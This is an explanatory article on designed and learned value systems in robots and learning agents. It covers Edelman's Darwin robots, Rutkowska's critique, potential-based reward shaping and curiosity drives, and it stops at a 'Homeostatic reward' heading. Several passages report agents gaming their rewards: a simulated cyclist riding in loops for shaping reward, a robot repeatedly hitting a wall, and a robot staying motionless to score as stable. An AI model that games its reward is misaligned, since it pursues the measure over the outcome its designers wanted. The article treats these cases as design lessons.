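# Designed and learned value systems in autonomous agents

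## What is a value system in an autonomous agent?

In robotics and neuroscience, a value system is the part or process of an agent that evaluates how good the agent's situation is and uses the evaluation to steer learning. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a simulated creature, and it is autonomous to the extent that it acts and learns without outside control. A circuit that becomes active whenever light falls on the middle of a camera image can serve as a value system, so "value" here has little to do with moral conviction. A designer, or evolution over generations, can fix such a system in advance. Alternatively, the agent might develop some of its standards during its own lifetime, as it acts and learns. Roboticists have disagreed since at least the 1990s about how much each approach can achieve.

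A robot with a camera, a jointed arm and a touch sensor at the fingertip has to learn to reach for an object. At the start, the connections between its visual neurons and its motor neurons have random strengths, and the arm flails. An engineer could program the correct movements, but many combinations of joint angles put the hand in the same place, and a program written for one arm fails on an arm of slightly different length. Alternatively, the robot could try movements and keep the ones that work. But the activity in its motor circuits doesn't show whether a swing ended beside the object or in empty air. A human teacher could score every attempt, but then the robot would learn only while the teacher was there.

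In their textbook *Understanding Intelligence*, the roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier say that an autonomous agent needs its own means of judging what is good for it, and that a value system provides one. Rohde and Di Paolo quote the passage at the start of their paper *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*.

### Learning from a value signal

A value system's output at a given moment is a value signal, which strengthens or weakens whatever the agent has just done. In value-dependent learning, this signal controls how much the connections change.

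In the reaching robot it works as follows. The camera picks up the object, activity spreads from visual neurons to motor neurons, and the arm moves. Each connection that took part keeps a short-lived trace of its activity. If the hand comes near the object, the value system becomes active and broadcasts one signal to the whole network. Every connection then changes by an amount that depends on its own recent activity and on the broadcast. In its simplest form the rule is:

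weight change = learning rate × input activity × output activity × value signal

The weight is the strength of a connection, the input activity is that of the sending neuron, and the output activity is that of the receiving neuron. The learning rate is a small constant. Without the last factor, the rule is Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Hebbian learning alone would entrench the arm's misses as well as its hits.

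Suppose the learning rate is 0.1. A neuron that responds to objects on the left has an activity of 0.8, a motor neuron that swings the arm left has an activity of 0.5, and the connection between them has a weight of 0.30. The hand lands next to the object, and the value signal is 1. The weight increases by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.04, to 0.34. The same signal also reaches the connection to this motor neuron from a neuron that responds to objects on the right. That neuron has an activity of only 0.05, so the weight of its connection increases by only 0.0025. If the arm had missed, the value signal would have been 0 and neither weight would have changed. Some versions also allow negative signals; a value of −0.5 would have lowered the first weight by 0.02.

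The broadcast sends the same number to all connections, and their own activity determines which of them change. The number doesn't specify which joint should have moved, or how far. This makes the method simple to build but rather crude, because a connection that was active by coincidence during a success grows too. Over many trials, the connections that help to produce successes grow more than the rest because they are active at successes more often. But the process is slow and noisy, and two robots with the same value system will end up with different wiring.

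The single broadcast is modelled on the brain. *Developmental robotics* (Lungarella, Metta and colleagues, 2003), a survey of robots that borrow ideas from child development, describes the neuromodulatory systems of mammals as small groups of neurons, such as those that release dopamine and noradrenaline, whose fibres reach large parts of the brain. These systems respond to events such as novelty, pain and reward, and they briefly affect large populations of neurons in a roughly uniform way across wide regions. According to the survey, one of their roles is to act as value systems by changing how readily other connections learn.

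### Neuronal group selection and Darwin III

Value-dependent learning grew out of the theory of neuronal group selection, which the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman first published in 1978. In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) argues that the brain must work by selection among variants, as evolution does, rather than as a computer that carries out instructions on coded information. His first reason is that the fine wiring of brains varies between individuals of one species far more than any engineered machine could tolerate. His second is that a newborn animal's sensory input is unlabelled, since nothing in the light on the retina marks where one object ends and the next begins.

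In Edelman's theory, selection in the brain acts on neuronal groups, each made up of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. Cell division, migration and death produce many varied groups during development. Experience then strengthens some synapses (the connections between neurons) and weakens others, so that groups whose activity led to adaptive behaviour respond more readily the next time. This selection depends on differences in how far synapses grow, rather than on differences in reproduction as in natural selection. Meanwhile, separate maps in the brain exchange signals in both directions. This process, which Edelman calls reentry, joins together the responses to a single object's colour, shape and movement.

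Any selection process needs a criterion. Survival and reproduction act far too slowly to select among the movements of one arm within a lifetime, so value serves as the criterion instead. Edelman holds that if no program controls a system's behaviour, the system must contain structures that reflect earlier evolutionary selection, and that these structures respond to the adaptive worth of an action without prior experience.

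Edelman's group tested the idea in Darwin III, a computer simulation of a stationary creature with one movable eye, a four-jointed arm, and simulated neurons for vision, touch and the sense of joint position. One random number generator moves objects of various shapes across its field of view, and another drives its initial neural activity. One of the creature's built-in values is that seeing is better than not seeing. The simulation implements this value by strengthening recently active synapses when the centre of the retina receives strong stimulation. This rule does not specify how to move the eye. In *Computation, Dynamics and Sensory-Motor Development*, Rutkowska (1996) describes a separate value scheme for the arm, which treats a hand near the object as good and strengthens only the patterns of activity that brought it there.

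With experience, Darwin III's eye learned to follow moving objects. Its arm moved in many directions before training, but converged on the target afterwards. In another test, the group presented 55 objects, with eight trials for each, and Darwin III separated striped and bumpy objects from the rest. No two copies of Darwin III behaved identically.

When Edelman's group removed the value networks, the simulated creatures showed no convergent behaviour. Rutkowska adds that without them Darwin III never learned to reach with its arm. Edelman presents the result as expected, and it is, because nothing else in Darwin III distinguished a good movement from a bad one. The experiment is good evidence that this design needed value signals, but much weaker evidence that every learning agent needs a separate module to provide them. Rohde and Di Paolo point to simulated robots, produced by artificial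 evolution, in which one undivided network with fixed weights both controls behaviour and adjusts it over time. It is therefore safer to define a value system as a part *or process* of the agent.

A simulated world may also be too easy. Edelman concedes that the design of the networks and the stimuli could have unintentionally biased the outcome, and the group went on to build real machines. Darwin IV controlled a wheeled robot about a metre high, which learned to sort coloured blocks using value signals from an electrically conductive snout. Cutting or disturbing the value circuits abolished the behaviour here too.

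*Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes two later robots in more detail. Darwin VII picked up metal cubes and "tasted" them by measuring how well they conducted electricity. Cubes with striped tops conducted strongly, which counted as a good taste, and gave off a 3.9 kHz tone. Cubes with blotched tops conducted weakly and gave off a 3.3 kHz tone. At first the robot picked up both kinds equally often. After ten encounters with each kind, it responded correctly more than 90% of the time across seven "subjects", all the same physical robot but each with a different random set of initial connections. The value signal lasted nine simulation cycles of about 200 milliseconds each and was weighted most heavily at the fifth and sixth, so it influenced learning most strongly roughly a second after the taste.

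Darwin X had to find a platform that its camera could not see. An infrared sensor triggered the value system when the robot reached the platform. Over 16 trials, the median search time of nine Darwin X subjects fell from 532 seconds in the first four trials to 224 in the last four. Although the value signal came only at the end of a long search, the robot learned to head for the platform from different starting points.

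### Five things that are easily confused

Researchers from several fields use overlapping words for the quantities involved in this kind of learning. The table applies them to the reaching robot.

| Term | Meaning | In the reaching robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | A rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, which the agent learns to maximise over time | 1 when the fingertip touches the object, 0 otherwise |
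| Value function | The agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation | A high number when the hand is close to the object, a low one when the arm lies folded |
| Value signal | The momentary output of a value system, which strengthens or weakens what the agent has just done | A burst of activity as the hand nears the object |
| Goal | A description of an end state, which the agent uses to choose and plan its actions | "Hand on the object", from which a planner computes joint movements |
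| Evolutionary fitness | The success of a whole design in leaving copies of itself | The number of descendants that a controller has in the next generation |

A reward function scores the present moment, while a value function forecasts future reward. Programmers usually discount later rewards by a constant factor. If the factor is 0.9 for each movement and touching the object is worth 1, then a posture from which the hand will reach the object after three movements has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, although the reward in that posture is still 0. Confusingly, "value" has a different meaning in "value function", which is an estimate the agent has learned, than in "value signal", which is an event that causes learning. In many reinforcement-learning programs, the closest equivalent to the value signal is the prediction error, the amount by which things turned out better or worse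 than the value function had forecast.

Value schemes also resemble goals, and Rutkowska thinks the resemblance is uncomfortably close. Both specify an end state that somebody considers desirable and determine when activity has succeeded. But a robot can use a goal to work out beforehand which movements will reach it, whereas Darwin III's value scheme operates only once the hand has arrived and so plays no part in choosing the movement.

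Edelman designed the values in Darwin III to stand for traits that would have contributed to fitness in the creature's imagined ancestry. Satisfying a value may not improve fitness in an individual case, since a hand near a hot stove satisfies the reaching scheme as fully as a hand near food. Rutkowska compares value schemes to the fitness functions that programmers write for genetic algorithms, which breed controllers over many generations and keep the best. The two have a similar role, but a fitness function scores a complete controller after a trial, whereas a value signal changes single connections while the agent is running. A fixed standard used to judge a reward function itself, such as survival or a task score, is the outer objective.

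### Value-dependent learning and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Lungarella and colleagues distinguish it from value-dependent learning in two ways. First, value-dependent schemes typically specify the neural mechanisms by which a stimulus can modulate learning and by which an organism senses the consequences of its actions, while reinforcement learning supplies computational principles and usually leaves such mechanisms open. Second, the signal in reinforcement learning typically comes from the environment, whereas in value-dependent learning the agent provides its own, which they call self-teaching.

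The contrast in mechanism is fairly solid, although it reflects how closely a model describes a brain, and the same learning process could be described either way. The contrast in where the signal comes from is less solid. In the formal theory of reinforcement learning, "the environment" means everything outside the learning algorithm, including the robot's own body. A theorist would therefore count a touch sensor in the robot's fingertip as part of the environment, while a roboticist would count it as part of the agent. The signal behind Darwin VII's preference for conductive cubes could likewise be classed as coming from either the agent or the environment.

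Other authors have not kept the two apart. Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994), in *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, which came out of Edelman's own group, already discuss how their model relates to models of reinforcement learning. Rohde and Di Paolo say that a value system can be seen as generating a reinforcement signal internally, which largely removes the second contrast. Many researchers now call a reward intrinsic when the agent computes it internally, for instance for novelty, instead of receiving it from the task. The term "value system" has since broadened further. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, counts robot motivations as artificial value systems, and describes a utility model that lets an agent reach its goals by following paths of rising utility through the space of possible situations, which is close to what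 a value function does. In recent robotics, "value system" can therefore mean the source of a learning signal, a learned forecast, or the full set of motives and goals.

### Innate and acquired value

An innate value is a value signal that is present before the agent has any experience. Lungarella and colleagues give the examples of behaviour that satisfies appetite or keeps the body in balance. An acquired value is a value signal that comes to respond to new events through experience. Both terms go back to Friston and colleagues, who showed in a simulated nervous system that initially neutral cues can acquire value if the connections into the value system can change through learning.

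Darwin VII had both fixed and modifiable connections to its value system. The connections from its taste sensors were fixed, so a conductive cube produced a value signal on the first encounter. Those from its visual and auditory areas could change with experience, so stripes and tones could come to influence the value system without anyone having programmed them to. The value system for Darwin III's arm could not change in this way, and Rutkowska's main complaint is that the arm could learn new movements but not new values.

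In 2003 the built-in values of working robots were still very simple. Lungarella and colleagues cite "light is better than no light" and a preference for face-like blobs over other blobs. They accept that an autonomous robot needs some initial values and drives, but leave open how specific or general these must be for adaptive behaviour to get started, and "how much has to be predefined, and how much should be acquired". These machines suggest that at least something must be predefined. Darwin VII, for example, learned to value stripes and tones only because it already valued taste.

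## Why does a fixed value system limit what an agent can learn?

A designer who fixes a value system in advance has to decide how specific to make it. In *Understanding Intelligence*, quoted by Rohde and Di Paolo, Pfeifer and Scheier call this a "trade-off between specificity and generality of value systems". A very specific value system favours particular movements or stimuli, so the agent's behaviour never becomes very flexible. A very general one, at the extreme something like "staying alive is good", fits almost any behaviour and gives the agent little guidance on what to try.

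Some narrowing of what an agent can learn is unavoidable. Lungarella and colleagues say that value systems bias perception, and they regard these biases as necessary for any learning. But the same biases can also rule out useful behaviour.

### Food and light on a line

Imagine an agent that lives on a line of positions numbered 0 to 20. It starts at 0, where it can only step forward, and at 20 it can only step back. At every other position, it initially steps forward or back with equal probability. There is food at 20, with a lamp above it.

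Suppose first that the value system is general and becomes active only when the agent reaches the food. Let t(k) be the average number of steps the agent needs to get from position k to position k + 1. From 0 it needs exactly one step, so t(0) = 1. From any later position it takes one step, and half the time that step goes the wrong way, after which the agent has to return to k and try again:

t(k) = 1 + ½ × [t(k − 1) + t(k)], which simplifies to t(k) = t(k − 1) + 2

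The averages are therefore 1, 3, 5 and so on, up to 39 for the move from 19 to 20, and they add up to 400. The agent takes 400 steps on average to reach its first value signal, although the direct route takes 20. The wait grows with the square of the distance, so a line twice as long would take 1,600 steps on average. The first signal is also of limited use, because a short-lived trace of activity covers only the last few steps before the food.

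A more specific value system could respond to every step that brings the agent closer to the lamp. The agent would then get immediate feedback on every such step, including the first. The first step is forced, but the agent chooses each step from position 1 onwards. It should soon learn to keep walking forward, which takes it to the food in 20 steps.

If the food is now at 0 and the lamp stays at 20, the specific signal strengthens the step that takes the agent away from the food, so the agent gets better at leaving with practice. It ends up moving back and forth between 19 and 20, where each return to the lamp produces another value signal, and it never eats. An untrained agent with the general signal finds the food again after 40 steps on average. Its first step must be from 0 to 1, and by symmetry, getting back from 1 to 0 takes as long as getting from 19 to 20, which is 39 steps on average.

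The specific signal worked only because the designer knew that the lamp and the food were in the same place, and it stopped working when they were separated. The example exaggerates the disadvantage of a general signal because the general signal in it is also rare. With food at every third position, the same general rule would produce frequent feedback. Generality is a disadvantage mainly when success is far away and the agent is unlikely to reach it by accident.

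Temporary restrictions can also help a learner. Lungarella and colleagues report a hypothesis that newborns benefit from their poor eyesight because it reduces the information they have to process. They also describe the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein's proposal that people learning a new movement first hold joints such as the wrist and ankle stiff, and free them later. More recent studies found that the number of freely moving joints can fall as well as rise with practice, depending on the task. These restrictions change as the learner develops, whereas a fixed value system stays equally narrow throughout the agent's life.

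### Rutkowska's objections

Rutkowska asked in 1996 whether value schemes were a vestigial "ghost in the machine". She suspected that researchers who claimed to show behaviour emerging from experience had built the outcome into the agent beforehand. She made four objections, mostly with Darwin III's reaching arm in mind.

One objection is that value schemes are inbuilt goals. The designer builds an observer's description of the task into the agent as a working part, where it also serves as a rule for when the agent's activity stops. Rutkowska writes that this "looks a lot like predetermination of developmental outcomes". That is a fair description of the outcome, since reaching was the only thing Darwin III's arm could learn, but the scheme did not specify the movements. The objection is also too broad if it applies to every standard that an agent might learn from, because even "food is good"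 marks some end states as desirable. It is stronger against standards that describe a single task.

Rutkowska also objects that the approach leaves evolution to explain where the values come from. Darwin III's evolutionary history was imaginary, and a person wrote its values. If evolution had supplied them, it might account for much of what the theory credits to individual experience, and someone would still have to explain how they evolved. This is a serious objection to the claim that reaching organised itself, but it matters less to an engineer, because a robot works equally well wherever its values come from.

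Replacing the designer with simulated evolution doesn't remove the problem, because the programmer still has to write a fitness function. Rutkowska notes that some researchers who deny that real evolution optimises anything still use fitness functions because their systems need them. Rohde and Di Paolo encountered this difficulty when they evolved simulated robots to approach a light and estimate their own performance. They refined the formula for scoring the estimates many times, but selection still sometimes replaced solutions they considered good with less sophisticated ones.

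The third objection is that value schemes merely tune existing behaviour. Rutkowska compares Darwin III's training records with an experiment on chicks by the psychologist Eckhard Hess. A newly hatched chick scatters its pecks and rarely hits the grain, but over a couple of weeks the pecks converge on it. Hess fitted some chicks with prisms that shifted their view sideways. Their pecks also converged, but on a spot to one side of the grain. These chicks had refined a link between seeing and pecking that they already possessed, rather than learning from their successes where to peck.

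Darwin III learned to reach, so the comparison is less damaging to it than it looks. If the ability had been inborn, Darwin III would still have reached clumsily after Edelman's group disconnected the value scheme, but it could not reach at all. Darwin III should also be able to learn to correct for prisms. They would shift its view of the hand and the object together, so the hand would appear to be near the object only when it really was, and the value scheme would stay inactive during misses. However, as its designers accepted, Darwin III could not acquire new values.

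### The object-sorting robot

Rutkowska's remaining objection, which she calls restrictive semantics, seems the hardest to answer. A scheme such as "the hand is near the object" describes one behaviour and even names the body part involved. Rutkowska points out that human development is much less tied to particular body parts or senses. Children whose arms did not develop normally because of the drug thalidomide routinely grasp things with their legs and feet. A value scheme written for hands would remain inactive when such a child reached a toy with a foot. Some infants get about by sitting cross-legged and pulling themselves along with their arms, and infants deciding whether to cross an apparent drop can feel the surface instead of seeing its depth.

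Her main example is a real robot from a paper by Scheier and Pfeifer (1995), *Classification as Sensory-Motor Coordination*. The robot learned to distinguish objects it could grasp, objects it could push, and objects it should ignore. These categories depended on the robot's body as well as the objects' size and weight. Grasping and pushing each needed an explicit value scheme that reinforced the activity leading to them, because differences between the objects were not enough to produce different behaviour.

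Random variation in this robot's movements might well lead it to slap a block. But none of its value schemes responds to slapping, so the value signal stays at 0 and the robot learns nothing from the slap, however often it occurs. Human infants, by contrast, readily take up slapping and shaking when they handle objects. The designer could add a scheme for slapping, but the robot would still have none for shaking, and Rutkowska doubts that infants could have a separate value scheme for every behaviour they come to display.

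The robot still learned within these limits. It sorted objects by interacting with them, so nobody had to label them. A fixed standard can also leave room for unexpected behaviour if it specifies a result rather than a movement. *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents* (Pfeifer and Scheier, 1998) describes an experiment by Nolfi that makes this plausible. Nolfi wanted a small wheeled robot to distinguish walls from small cylinders using six infrared sensors. He first recorded sensor readings from 180 orientations and 20 distances, and trained neural networks to classify them. The simplest networks classified 22% of the readings correctly, and networks with an extra layer of neurons averaged 35%. A stationary robot's readings were too ambiguous, because the same object produces very different patterns from different angles.

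Nolfi then evolved controllers that could move the robot. Fitness depended only on how much time the robot spent within 8 centimetres of the cylinder, not on how it moved. The successful robots kept moving back and forth and slightly from side to side in front of the cylinder, and so stayed within a narrow range of angles and distances.

This discovery took about 25 million actions, most or all of them in simulation. Nolfi used 100 controllers in each of 100 generations, and each controller had five trials of 500 actions. This was selection across generations, and a single robot learning during its own lifetime could hardly make so many attempts. The experiment therefore supports the general end of Pfeifer and Scheier's trade-off, where a broad criterion can allow solutions that no one planned, but only after a very long search.

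Rutkowska's own remedy has the same drawback. In a 1997 passage that Rohde and Di Paolo quote, she writes that greater flexibility "requires some more general purpose style of value". With such a value, a slap might affect what the robot learns, but the robot would also get less help with learning to grasp. One compromise is to combine values of different breadth. Rohde and Di Paolo mention Sporns and Edelman's suggestion that value systems might interact or form hierarchies of specificity. Another compromise is to reward something as broad as novelty. *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning* (Merrick, 2010) tested four systems for motivating exploration on a Lego robot, including novelty-seeking.

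### Reward shaping

Reward shaping is a more exact way to handle the trade-off in reinforcement learning. Designers keep a general reward for success and add smaller rewards for signs of progress. If they choose the extra rewards carelessly, the agent learns to collect those instead. Suppose the food is back at 20 and worth 1, the trial ends when the agent eats, and every step towards the food also earns 1. Ignoring discounting, an agent that walks straight there earns 20 + 1 = 21, but one that takes 60 steps forward and 40 back before eating earns 60 + 1 = 61. Randløv and Alstrøm met the same problem in 1998 when they gave extra reward to a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. The program rode in a loop, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

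In 1999 the computer scientists Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to prevent this. The designer gives every state, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number called its potential, which expresses how promising that state looks. The agent then receives, on top of the ordinary reward for each step:

shaping reward = discount × potential(next state) − potential(state)

On the line, the potential could be minus the distance to the food, which is −20 at the start and 0 at the food. If the discount factor is 1, each step forward gives a shaping reward of 1 and each step back gives −1. An agent that walks straight to the food receives a total of 20, as does one that takes 60 steps forward and 40 back, so moving back and forth no longer increases the total.

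The cancellation also works with a discount factor below 1. Along any path, the potential of each intermediate state is added to the total when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and the discounting makes the two amounts equal. The total is therefore minus the potential of the starting state, provided that the final state has a potential of 0 or the trial never ends. On the line, this is 20 for every route. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state, and adding the same constant to the total reward of every policy cannot change which one is best. With a discount factor of 0.9, the quickest route to the food is still the best after shaping.

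Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all changes to a reward function that preserve optimal policies.

Shaping softens the trade-off because the reward for food, which defines success, can remain general while the potential, which provides early guidance, can be as specific as the designer likes. Mistakes in the potential are also less harmful than mistakes in a value system. Suppose the food moves to 0, each visit to it is worth 1 without ending the trial, and the designer forgets to change the potential. A round trip from 0 to 1 and back earns 1 for the food, because the potential adds 1 on the way out and subtracts 1 on the way back. At the lamp, a round trip from 20 to 19 and back earns nothing. Food is still the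 better aim in the long run, and an agent that keeps exploring can discover this, which it could not do with the lamp signal alone. But the mistaken potential would push the agent towards the lamp at first, so shaping would probably slow learning here.

How much shaping helps therefore depends on what the designer knows. Many reinforcement-learning programs store Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives the shaping rewards. Under a broad class of policies, the two agents also behave indistinguishably. A potential is thus equivalent to initial estimates that the designer could have entered before learning began.

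The best potential would be a value function whose forecasts were all correct. Every best action would then earn a total of zero on average, and every mistake would immediately earn less than zero. But a designer who could write down this function would already have solved the task, so there would be little need for an agent to learn it.

Reward shaping also does not help the robot that cannot learn to slap. If the original reward function gives no credit for slapping, adding a potential cannot make slapping worthwhile, because the theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same. Shaping therefore preserves the engineer's omissions as well as the intended task. The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, which an agent with a short lifetime may never find.

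Evidence from complicated robots also came slowly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most studies of whether the method speeds learning used grid-worlds (small simulated mazes of squares) or other systems with few variables. Robotics researchers had mostly used ordinary shaping, which lacks the guarantee.

### Where fixed values are enough

A fixed value system may be the sensible choice for the many machines that don't need to learn behavior outside its limits. Its results are fairly predictable even when the details of the learning are not. All seven Darwin VII subjects came to prefer the conductive cubes, although their initial connections differed. Nobody could have forecast the strength of a particular connection, but the preference was much easier to forecast because the designers had built in its source.

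An engineer can also find faults in a fixed value system by reading it. In the lamp example, the rule refers to the lamp but not to the food. Before the agent runs, someone can work out when the two might not be found together and decide whether those cases matter. If the agent had instead learned to value the lamp through experience, the same fault would lie in the strengths of many connections, and finding it would take experiments on the trained agent.

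In a stable environment, the narrow signal may be better. If the lamp is bolted to the feeder, rewarding steps towards the light spares the agent an average of 400 steps of wandering and does it no harm later. Some needs are stable in the same way. A battery-powered robot always needs charge, so there's little reason to let it learn whether charge is good, though it may have plenty to learn about where to find a socket.

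These advantages depend on the designer anticipating the conditions in which the agent will work. Rohde and Di Paolo object that a value system with prespecified criteria needs its dedicated input and output channels to remain intact, and can cope only with situations its designer could foresee. Engineers can solve much of the first problem by testing the sensors and fitting spares. The second is harder, because reading the rule helps only if someone thinks to ask what would happen if the food moved.

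## Can general drives such as curiosity replace task-specific values?

A designer who can't foresee what an agent will need to learn could still fix its value system in advance if the system doesn't refer to any particular task. It might reward the agent for encountering something new or for improving its predictions of any kind. The same rule would then work for a robot arm, a walking robot or a program in a maze. It would also help the object-sorting robot that learned nothing from slapping a block. That robot can gradually learn to predict how far a slapped block will slide, so a drive that rewards better predictions would reinforce slapping even though nobody had planned for it.

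The practical case for general drives is that they save designers work. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) points out that a robot that learns throughout its life should eventually perform thousands of tasks, and that someone would otherwise have to design a reward function for each. Designers also misjudge which exercises would help a robot learn, because a task that looks easy to a person may be hard for the robot's learning algorithm.

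In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan make the idea of a general drive more precise by calling a motivation intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information is about. A reward for surprising sensor readings qualifies, because a program can compute surprise without knowing whether the numbers come from a camera or a thermometer. Hunger arises inside the body and would count as intrinsic in common usage, but it does not qualify under this definition because a hunger signal needs a sensor that measures energy.

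### Novelty and prediction error

Novelty depends on how often and how recently the agent has met a situation. In a typical model, the reward falls each time the situation recurs and slowly recovers while it is absent. Prediction error depends instead on how wrong the agent's forecast was. The agent learns to predict its next sensor readings from its present readings and its chosen action, and then receives:

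reward for error = distance between predicted and actual readings

Novelty is different from unpredictability. A blank wall in an unfamiliar corridor is new but easy to predict, while the next roll of a familiar die is hard to predict.

In *Novelty and Reinforcement Learning in the Value System of Developmental Robots*, Huang and Weng (2002) combined such a reward with a teacher's approval and disapproval. They call their measure novelty but compute it as a prediction error. Their robot, SAIL, had two cameras on a movable neck, which it could turn left, turn right or keep still at each step. A teacher could give it a reward of 1 or a punishment of −1, and its total reward was a weighted sum of these and the novelty. Huang and Weng gave punishment the largest weight and novelty the smallest, because punishment typically changes an animal's behaviour faster than other reinforcers do.

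Huang and Weng first tested the value system in simulation. The simulated robot began by staring straight ahead, because they had given staring a higher initial value, and then started to look around. After about 300 steps, it could predict what it would see whichever action it took. All three actions were then worth roughly zero, and it chose among them at random. Psychologists call this loss of response to a repeated stimulus habituation. When they added a moving toy to the central view, the robot went back to staring. They then punished staring and rewarded right turns, and the robot learned to turn right almost every time, despite the toy.

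The physical robot also turned towards a toy that someone kept moving. But the experimenters were rewarding it for looking at the toy at the time, so this test can't show how much of the effect came from novelty.

The simulated toy also reveals a weakness in the method. The program made the toy "move" by picking one of several images at random whenever the robot looked that way. The robot could never predict the next image, so it kept receiving a reward for staring, however long it had watched. Huang and Weng present this as a preference for novelty, and it may be a reasonable model of an infant watching a moving toy. However, an agent that has learned all it can about a random process will still receive a reward for watching it. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a robot that seeks prediction errors keeps running fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of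 mechanics, but the robot doesn't know enough about its body and the wall to predict it.

### Learning progress

A reward for learning progress depends on how fast the error is falling:

reward for progress = average error a short time ago − average error now

Suppose an agent can watch either a toy that it can learn to predict or the static on an untuned television. Over five visits to the toy, its prediction error falls from 0.8 to 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, while its error for the static stays at 0.9. If the reward is the error itself, five visits to the toy earn 3.0 and five to the static earn 4.5. Learning about the toy reduces its reward, which makes the static relatively more attractive. If the reward is progress, measured as the reduction in error, the toy earns 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the static earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Once the agent has learned what it can about the toy, that reward also falls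 to zero, and the agent has reason to look for something else.

In 2003, Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *Motivational principles for visual know-how development*, tried a version of this rule on AIBO, a four-legged robot made by Sony. The robot could turn its head sideways and up and down, and its vision system reported only the position of the brightest point in the camera image. The value system used six variables:

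- Predictability was 1 minus the current prediction error.
- Familiarity was how often the robot had recently experienced the same change in its readings.
- Four stability variables measured how close the two coordinates of the head, and the two coordinates of the light in the image, stayed to their recent averages.

The agent was rewarded for high stability, but for predictability and familiarity it was rewarded only when they increased. For example, if error falls from 0.8 to 0.4, predictability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so the reward is 0.4.

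Kaplan and Oudeyer first tested these motivations separately, in a simulation with a light that swung back and forth. The rewards for rising predictability and familiarity made the robot explore. The reward for a stable head made it stop moving. The reward for a stable light made it follow the light, though it had no rule for doing so, because the light stays in the same part of the image only if the head moves with it. In a ten-minute test in an office, the real robot moved its gaze around one bright patch until it found another, switched between the two several times, and then explored further.

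The tracking behaviour is good evidence that an abstract criterion can produce a recognisable skill. But the designers, Kaplan and Oudeyer, still influenced which skill emerged. They wanted the robot to pay attention to several lights, so they weighted four of the variables equally and set the weights for head stability to zero, because a drive to hold its head still would make the robot explore less. Each drive was general, but they chose the combination for a particular task. They suggest that another system could adjust the weights automatically, but that system would need its own predefined criteria.

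Their reward can also be positive when the robot has learned nothing. If the error for static alternates between 0.85 and 0.95, the robot receives 0.1 at every second step, because the rule rewards rises in predictability and ignores falls. The mistake is larger when the robot switches activities. If it looks from the static, with an error of 0.9, to a blank wall, with an error of 0.1, it receives 0.8, twice what it received for learning about the toy. Oudeyer and colleagues identify this second problem in earlier progress-based systems and say it would lead a robot to keep switching between activities instead of practising any of them.

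The robot's program compares prediction errors only within similar situations. It stores the robot's experiences and divides them into regions, splitting a region in two when it contains too many examples. Each region has its own predictor and its own record of errors. To measure progress in a region, the program averages about 25 recent errors and subtracts the result from the same average 15 predictions earlier. Apart from some random actions, the robot chooses an action from the region where recent progress was greatest.

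They tested this in a simulated room with a wheeled robot and a toy that reacted to the pitch of the robot's sounds. One band of pitches made the toy move at random, so the robot couldn't learn to predict its distance. A second band made the toy jump to the robot, so its distance was easy to predict. A third band made the toy stand still, so its distance depended on how the robot drove its wheels. After about 250 steps of undirected behaviour, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it. It later switched to the sounds that made the toy stand still, where the distance was harder to predict but still learnable. It rarely made the sounds that led to random movement.

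Over 100 repetitions, the robot learned the harder band about 2.6 times faster on average than one that acted at random, and its final predictions were slightly better. The random robot was ahead at first, however, because the curious one spent its early steps on the easy sounds. The test also suited the method, because the three kinds of situation could be told apart by pitch alone and the program's first split separated the easy sounds from nearly all the others. In a less orderly environment, the program might take much longer to find regions where progress is a meaningful measure.

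A second experiment placed an AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with objects it could bite, bash or look at. The robot began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those in which it could learn nothing. The designers did not program this order, although they did supply the biting and bashing movements.

### Merrick's comparison

Merrick compared three drives on the same Lego Mindstorms robot, the Crab, which had one motor for its left legs, another for its right legs, and sensors for motor position, acceleration and tilt. She tested four versions that used the same reinforcement-learning method and differed only in the source of the reward. The first rewarded novelty. The second rewarded interest, which was highest for moderately novel situations. The third rewarded what Merrick called competence, which kept a situation rewarding until the learning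 algorithm's errors there had become small. The fourth gave random rewards as a baseline.

Each version ran five times for 4,000 steps, or about half an hour. Merrick looked for cycles, sequences of postures that the robot repeated, and defined stability as the share of time it spent in them. All three drives produced significantly more stable behaviour than random rewards, but she found no significant difference among the three. The novelty and interest versions returned to the same cycles for short periods, while the competence version practised each cycle for longer and usually only once.

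The behaviour was disappointing, as none of the drives led the Crab to walk. Most cycles were one to three actions long, such as raising and lowering the legs. A few were much longer, up to 106 postures, but had no clear function. Stability was also an imperfect measure of success. A version of the interest drive without an aversion to very familiar situations scored very highly for stability by keeping the robot in its starting posture for its whole life.

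A simpler robot, the Ant, had learned to walk in earlier work. It had a single motor for all its legs, and its reward favoured cycles and penalised holding a posture. Both features made the problem easier, because the body had fewer possible movements and the reward was closer to a description of walking. The comparison suggests that the trade-off between specific and general values still applies when the general value is curiosity.

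Merrick also found that novelty worked at least as well as interest despite noisy sensors. She attributes this to random readings not recurring consistently enough for the robot to learn to seek them. Noise is therefore likely to trap a robot only if the robot can reliably find its source, such as a television or a wall.

### Homeostatic reward

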